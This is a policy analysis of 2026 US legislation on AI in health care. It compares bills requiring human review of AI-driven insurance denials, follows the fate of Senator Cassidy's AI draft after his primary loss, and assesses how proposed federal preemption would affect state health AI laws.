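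Attention has since widened to other uses of AI. On November 10, Representatives Chris Pappas of New Hampshire and Lloyd Doggett of Texas led 23 members in asking GAO to investigate how hospitals and insurers use AI for administrative work, according to Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Leads Call for GAO Investigation into AI Use* (2026). Including hospitals makes sense because they increasingly use software to write the requests and appeals that insurers' software processes.

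### The House bills on insurers

Landsman's Doctors Not AI Act (H.R. 10210), introduced on September 1, 2026, is the measure closest to a bar on AI denials. Its other sponsors are Buddy Carter of Georgia and Tom Barrett of Michigan, both Republicans, and Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and a doctor.

The bill would apply to employers' health plans and to the policies insurers sell to groups and individuals. It would cover plans that employers fund themselves, which state laws on AI denials mostly cannot regulate. It would not apply to Medicare Advantage, so it would not help patients like the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit.

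Congressman Tom Barrett's *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026) explains that the bill would require a qualified, licensed professional to make "any decision" that care is not medically necessary, using independent clinical judgment. Insurers could still use AI to help process claims, but they would have to disclose its use, include its output in the case record, and make that record available to the patient. According to Skeete, a reviewer could not presume that the output was valid, and the denial notice would have to give the reviewer's credentials.

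Federal law already bars health plans from limiting mental health care more strictly than other medical care. The bill would also treat AI review as one of those limits, so an insurer could violate the law by running its software on every request for therapy but few requests for knee surgery.

Enforcement would probably depend on existing powers, because the bill amends three laws that Congress often uses together to regulate private coverage. State regulators and HHS enforce such rules against insurers, the Labor Department enforces them against employers' plans, and the Internal Revenue Service can tax employers whose plans break them. No new fine appears in the sponsors' summaries. Patients in employers' plans can already sue over a denial, but they usually recover only the benefit they should have received, so an insurer that loses pays little more than if it had approved the care.

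FastDemocracy's *HR 10210* (2026) lists three House committees that must consider the bill: Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Education and Workforce. The bill had not advanced by October 8.

Two doctors, New Jersey Democrat Herb Conaway and North Carolina Republican Greg Murphy, introduced an earlier bill for Medicare Advantage, the Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act (H.R. 9734), on July 16, the day of the Senate vote. It would require a qualified physician to review any AI-assisted denial of prior authorization and sign a statement that AI did not generate or dictate the denial. Conaway's *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (2026) quotes the president of the American Medical Association strongly supporting the bill.

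This bill's enforcement provisions are more detailed than those in Landsman's. According to PolicyRisk's *Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act*, plans would have to keep records for 10 years and report their AI-based denials to HHS every 90 days. HHS could audit them and inspect their algorithms. The patient's doctor would receive the signed statement and could speak directly with the physician who signed it.

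The bill's schedule is already a problem because its requirements would start with the 2027 plan year, while HHS would have a year after enactment to write the regulations. The bill will expire with this Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so any successor will need new dates.

Two other House bills from April 2026 would change prior authorization in the same private Medicare plans. The Stop Deadly Denials Act (H.R. 8377) would end it for everything except Part D drugs and supplemental benefits, and HHS could penalize plans that kept using it. John Joyce's Medicare Advantage Improvement Act (H.R. 8375) would keep prior authorization but make it faster, giving plans 72 hours to decide a standard request and 24 hours to decide an urgent one. For some services with approval rates of at least 90 percent, plans would have to decide in real time, according to *Bipartisan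 House bill targets MA prior authorization, denial practices* (Becker's). Joyce's bill would also require automated denials to include information for the doctor about the documentation involved.

### Three tests of the wording

In the simplest case, software refuses to pay without human involvement. In a harder case, software recommends a refusal and a physician signs it in a few seconds, as happened with Cigna's PxDx. In the third, software approves the requests it can and passes the rest to staff. The table shows what each bill would do, according to its sponsors and the published summaries.

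| Bill and coverage | Software refuses alone | Physician signs in seconds | Software approves, staff handle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10210: employer and individual coverage | Forbidden if the refusal involves medical judgment | Forbidden, but hard to prove | Allowed |
| H.R. 9734: Medicare Advantage | Forbidden for prior authorization | Forbidden for prior authorization, with a signed statement and possible audit | Allowed |
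| H.R. 8377: Medicare Advantage | Ends most prior authorization | Ends most prior authorization | Ends most prior authorization |
| H.R. 6361: traditional Medicare | Ends WISeR | Ends WISeR | Ends WISeR |

Under Landsman's bill, software could still reject claims by itself when no medical judgment is involved, such as when a patient's policy has expired. An insurer might try to exploit this by writing medical criteria as clerical rules. For example, it could deny a vitamin D test as "not payable with this diagnosis code" instead of as unnecessary. Regulators would have to examine the reason for the rule rather than rely on how the insurer labels the denial.

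The two bills on AI review would treat PxDx differently. According to Barrett's summary, H.R. 10210 requires a professional's judgment for any medical-necessity denial, so whether a code-matching system counts as AI should not matter. Under H.R. 9734, the physician's duties begin only if AI assisted the denial, and an insurer could argue that its software was too simple to count as AI. H.R. 9734 also covers only prior authorization, but Cigna used PxDx after patients had received care.

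The same limit could leave a serious gap in the bill's protections for nursing care. Unless the bill defines prior authorization to include continued-stay decisions, such as the one that ended Gene Lokken's coverage, it would not apply to the practice that made nH Predict notorious.

Both bills would make it illegal for a physician to sign a denial within seconds, but someone has to discover that it happened. A doctor who can sign 60,000 denials in a month can also sign a statement of independent judgment for each one. The statements would still help, because a doctor might hesitate to put a false one in writing and HHS could see from the reports how many each reviewer had signed. Landsman's bill relies more on patients. A patient who received the AI's output could compare it with the denial letter and notice that the reviewer had copied it, but couldn't see how many other cases that reviewer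 handled the same day.

Automatic approval is mostly harmless, but it risks influencing how staff review the remaining requests. If software approves nine requests in ten, a nurse who receives the tenth knows that the software found something wrong, even if it made no recommendation. Insurers could reduce this effect by also sending nurses some requests that the software would have approved. A partial approval is also a partial denial, so if software approves only 10 of the 20 days of nursing care a doctor requested, a physician should have to review the refusal of the other 10.

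### A ban, a human reviewer or a free hand

H.R. 10210 and H.R. 9734 would require human review but, despite their titles, would not keep AI out of denials altogether. Texas law comes closer by forbidding an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly".

Supporters of a stricter ban can point out that reviewers tend to defer to software, and that the law can't easily require them to think independently. If the software makes no recommendation, the reviewer has to start from the patient's records. Model wording from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, would also bar software from delaying or modifying care, which might cover a tool that schedules the reviews at which coverage can end.

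But a ban would be difficult to define. Any program that sorts requests influences which ones people deny, so a ban taken literally could also prevent insurers from automating approvals. A ban also wouldn't ensure that people make the right decisions. Medicare Advantage plans were already wrongly denying some requests before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare.

Supporters of human review argue that it lets insurers keep the speed of automated approval while a qualified person takes responsibility for refusals. Carter, the Republican co-leader of H.R. 10210, accepts that AI can make claims processing more efficient but says it should never have the final say in denying necessary care, according to Congressman Greg Landsman's *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (2026). The review may still be a formality unless lawmakers also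 require insurers to report how long it takes.

Cost is a weaker objection to longer reviews than it first appears. Cigna's doctors rejected 300,000 claims in two months, spending 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Ten minutes each would have taken 50,000 hours, which is roughly 145 doctors working full-time for those two months. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $7.5 million, or $25 per claim. An insurer would still save money by reviewing and refusing a $350 test that the patient didn't need. It would have little reason to contest a $20 test, and patients would probably be better off if it stopped contesting such claims.

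Arizona's law avoids the problem of defining AI. Lawmakers began with a bill about AI in claims decisions, the AMA reported, but the final law requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and not rely solely on a recommendation from any source. The rule applies whether the recommendation comes from a neural network, a list of billing codes or a nurse's note. Congress could use the same approach and add disclosure rules for AI.

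Those who would leave insurers free to automate argue that software is faster, cheaper and more consistent than people. A doctor who learns within a minute that a request lacks a scan report can send it while the patient is still in the room. Under WISeR, patients have waited weeks even though human clinicians review the refusals. Speed is the best argument for Joyce's approach, and it applies well to missing paperwork. It doesn't apply to a judgment that a frail patient can safely go home, because an immediate mistake may be worse than waiting a day for the right decision.

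Insurers could also say that those that deny too much will lose customers to competitors, but patients would need good information to compare them. Many insurers must now publish their approval rates, denial rates and response times, but KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that these figures combine all medical services except drugs in each line of business. An insurer that approves almost every scan could refuse a large share of nursing stays and still report a high overall approval rate. People with coverage through work also often can't choose another insurer.

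Human review can also cause delays if insurers hire too few reviewers. A patient whose request sits in a queue for three weeks has not been denied, so a bill that regulates only denials gives that patient nothing to challenge. Joyce's deadlines would help, and Congress could combine them with the review requirements in either of the other bills. WISeR's record suggests that a deadline also needs a penalty, since its contractors already had a 72-hour deadline.

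## After the release: responses to the draft and its routes into law

By early December 2026, no public response to Cassidy's AI draft had come to light, including from device makers, hospitals, physicians' groups, health IT companies, patient groups, the Democrats on the HELP Committee or the Trump administration.

Many of these groups have taken positions on related subjects, but their views on the draft are hard to predict from those positions. The roughly 500 comments that RAPS counted, for example, were about the FDA's paper on generative AI. A device maker that wants quicker FDA decisions might still oppose Cassidy's version if it came with heavy monitoring duties.

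The silence is a little odd, because health groups usually respond to discussion drafts quickly. WEDI (2026), an association for electronic health data exchange and a statutory adviser to the health secretary, commented on a House AI draft within three weeks of its release in June. Cassidy's 340B draft drew objections almost as quickly. His office may have shown the AI text to only a few people, or groups may have emailed comments to the committee without publishing them. In either case, the draft could still have opponents.

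The March hearing on health records is the closest there is to evidence of Democrats' views. Bloomberg Government took it as an early sign that lawmakers wanted to oversee AI in health care, but the hearing took place months before the draft, and the senators were questioning an official about current practice.

### Cassidy's departure

Cassidy will not be in the Senate to argue for the draft in 2027, because he lost his bid for a third term in the Republican primary on May 16 (CBS News, *Letlow, Fleming advance to runoff in Louisiana GOP Senate primary, defeating Cassidy*). Representative Julia Letlow, whom President Trump had endorsed, took nearly 45 percent of the vote, and the state treasurer, John Fleming, took about 28 percent. Cassidy, who had voted to convict Trump at the 2021 impeachment trial, came third with nearly 25 percent and missed the runoff. Letlow won it (Beaumont and Brook,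 2026, *US Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary*).

Cassidy's term ends on January 3, 2027, and Parduhn called him the committee's "outgoing chair" in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections, so they will choose the next chair. The most likely choice is Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats. He chaired the committee from 2023 to early 2025, and Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, listed him as its ranking member, the senior member from the minority side. The ranking member usually becomes chair when control of the Senate changes, but there was no confirmation by early December that Sanders would.

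The CHRO Association, which represents personnel chiefs at large companies, predicted a concentrated push on Cassidy's remaining priorities before he leaves. These include 340B, health privacy and surprise medical bills, and they compete for the same few weeks. Parduhn reported that Cassidy had spent months holding roundtables on surprise billing with insurers, providers and others. There is no public sign of similar groundwork for the AI draft.

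### The weeks before January 3

The Health Tech Investment Act, Cassidy's privacy bill and the House bills on AI denials will lapse when this Congress ends unless they pass both chambers first. Cassidy's AI draft can't lapse because it has not been introduced, but he and his committee staff will no longer be there to work on it.

Too little time remains for the ordinary process of introduction, committee work and separate votes in each chamber. The only realistic route this year is a package, in which congressional leaders combine many unrelated provisions with a bill that has to pass, usually one that funds the government.

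Congress passed two earlier changes to health software law, the Cures Act and the section on change control plans, in the weeks after elections. But both ideas had been around by then for much longer than the few weeks Cassidy's draft would have had. The House had approved an early version of the Cures Act in July 2015, and the FDA had proposed change control plans more than three years before Congress adopted them.

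The draft would also have to compete with other health bills. *Doc pay, price transparency on Congress’ healthcare agenda* (Olsen, 2026) reports that lawmakers introduced or advanced many health bills in one week of July, on subjects including doctors' pay and price transparency. The House provision to block money for the WISeR pilot also needs a place in a spending law.

The election also changed the bargaining. Republicans have a reason to settle before they lose the majority, while Democrats can expect better terms in January. Republicans also need Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate for a package. A short provision might still pass, such as one ordering the FDA to report on how it could review software updates. A new division of responsibility between the FDA and ONC is much less likely.

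### The 2027 user-fee law

A better opportunity comes in 2027, because the FDA's authority to collect fees from device companies expires at the end of that September. Congress has renewed it every five years since creating the fees in 2002. Without the fees the agency would have to cut its review staff, which neither party nor the industry wants, so the renewal is one of the few health bills Congress can't easily leave undone. The HELP Committee writes the Senate's version, and the Energy and Commerce Committee writes the House's. Lawmakers often try to add other changes in FDA law to the renewal.

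The Senate HELP Committee's February report on the FDA could contribute to this effort. The committee said it planned "a collaborative, bipartisan process" for reform and that the report reflected initial input from patients, researchers, manufacturers and the FDA. A new chair, whether Sanders or someone else, could continue that work and would decide which parts to keep.

In the 2022 renewal, lawmakers negotiated a long list of FDA policy changes but failed to agree in time, and in September they renewed the fees with almost none of the changes. Many of them, including the section on change control plans, passed three months later in the year-end spending law. So a provision that misses the deadline can still become law, but it needs sponsors who will keep pressing for it, and Cassidy won't be one of them.

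Timing is a particular problem for rolling reviews because the FDA and the industry negotiate the size of the fees and the agency's deadlines before Congress writes the bill. The law requires the FDA to send Congress their recommendations by January 15, 2027. If Congress then added rolling reviews, the FDA would have new work that the fees did not cover.

The staffing cost would depend on how closely the agency examined each update. Quarterly updates could require 6,456 reviews a year. At 20 hours each, these would take about 72 full-time reviewers working 1,800 hours a year, and at 100 hours each, about 360. Companies that update often might accept a separate fee for this, but a firm that sells one stable product would resent paying for its competitors' updates. Congress could limit the cost by starting with a pilot for a few types of device.

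Any member of the next Congress could also introduce Cassidy's text as a new bill, separate from the fee law. A sponsor in the majority party would improve its chances. Martin Heinrich, the New Mexico Democrat who co-sponsored the Health Tech Investment Act, will still be in the Senate and could reintroduce the payment provisions, at least for Medicare. No senator has publicly taken up the other provisions.

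Smaller proposals may be easier to revive. The HEALTH AI Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would have the health department fund research on generative AI in health care. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2025 and had not had a vote by March 2026, according to Lieu's office. A grant program requires much less of Congress than a new regulatory system, and it would produce some of the evidence such a system needs.

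### Why the payment provision may need another committee

In the Senate, the HELP Committee oversees the FDA and ONC, and the Finance Committee oversees Medicare. A bill normally goes to the committee that handles its main subject, so a bill mostly about the FDA would go to HELP. If it also changed Medicare's rates, the Finance Committee's leaders would expect to approve that part and could hold up the whole bill if they weren't consulted.

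Cassidy was well placed to manage this because he sits on both committees. He attended the hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2024), which Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, chaired. Wyden is now the committee's ranking member and, as is usual for that position, its likely next chair. The accounting firm EY (2026) reported in May that Wyden and 17 other Democrats planned to work on long-term care, including the cost of home care and the quality of nursing homes. A payment guarantee for AI tools would have to compete with that work for money and attention.

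In the House, by contrast, the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the FDA and shares jurisdiction over hospital outpatient payment with the Ways and Means Committee, so Energy and Commerce could write most of a combined bill itself.

Congress could also split the bill, putting the oversight provisions into the user-fee law and the payment provisions into a Medicare bill. This would be simpler for the committees, but one half might pass without the other. If Congress exempted more software from FDA review but never passed the payment half, developers would face less regulation but gain no new source of revenue. If only the payment half passed, Medicare would pay for more AI tools while the FDA kept reviewing their updates one submission at a time. Cassidy's successors could avoid the Finance Committee by limiting the pathway to private insurance, but it would then do nothing for Medicare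 patients, who are among the heaviest users of scans.

### The dispute over state AI laws

Whatever route the draft takes, its sponsors will have to decide what happens to state laws on the same products. Congress has been divided over that question since at least July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Cassidy voted with the majority, but a vote that lopsided is little evidence of what he would want for health care.

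The most developed attempt since then is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

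The word "development" matters a great deal for health care. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), the proposal deals mainly with companies that build the most powerful models and leaves most organizations that use AI outside its direct scope. A hospital that runs a chatbot and a clinic with a note-taking tool are both users. Most state health AI laws would probably survive because they regulate what these users do or how a company presents a product to patients.

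The table applies the June draft's wording to five state laws. The last column is a judgment about wording that no court has interpreted.

| State law | What it requires | Would the June draft displace it? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, from January 2025 | Clinics must label clinical messages to patients that generative AI wrote, and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional reviewed the message | Unlikely |
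| Texas HB 149, from January 2026 | Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care | Unlikely |
| Illinois HB 1806, from August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy by AI, and therapists need a patient's consent before using AI with recorded or transcribed sessions | Probably not |
| Utah HB 452, from May 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots must disclose that the user is talking to AI, and may not sell users' health information | Probably not, but suppliers could argue otherwise |
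| California AB 2013, from January 2026 | Developers of generative AI must publish a summary of their training data | Likely |

The California law on training data, AB 2013, is the one hospitals might miss now that ONC's model cards are ending. It is a weak replacement for the cards, because a summary of a general-purpose model's data won't show how a product performs on a hospital's patients, and the law doesn't cover a sepsis model that only calculates a risk score. But the summaries are public, so a small hospital doesn't have to negotiate for them.

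The Illinois rule on recorded sessions requires therapists who use an ambient scribe to tell the patient in writing that they are using AI, and why. Older laws also apply to these tools. California, for instance, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, whether or not AI is involved. A federal law aimed at state AI rules would probably leave that requirement in place.

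Companies complain about differing state rules, but the burden depends on the kind of rule. A chatbot company could meet several states' disclosure duties with one carefully written notice, but to comply with Illinois's ban on AI therapy, it would have to stop offering that service there. Congress could set a national standard for notices and still let states decide whether software may practice a licensed profession.

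Some states are loosening rules instead. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) described states racing to set up "sandboxes", programs in which companies test health care AI under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. In it, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI argued that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, and that policy comes second. A sandbox can produce such proof if the state insists on seeing the results. States attract companies to sandboxes by relaxing rules, so a broad federal override of state rules could leave companies with little reason to take part.

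The executive branch has pursued the same goal through the courts. The December 2025 executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. The department would have a much stronger case if Congress passed an act with a clause overriding state laws. Horowitz found that states were still moving ahead of the federal government a year after the order.

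Democrats will have more say over any such clause from January. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal is specific to health care, but the first is relevant to Cassidy's earlier question about liability. Democrats who want patients to be able to sue are unlikely to accept a health AI bill that overrides state law without providing for lawsuits.

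Cassidy's draft could expand the states' role even without mentioning them. Federal device law limits the safety requirements that states can place on devices. If Congress moved more decision-support software out of the device definition and said nothing about state law, those limits would no longer apply to that software, and states could write their own safety rules for it. Developers that had lobbied to avoid FDA regulation might then have to follow separate rules in as many as 50 states.
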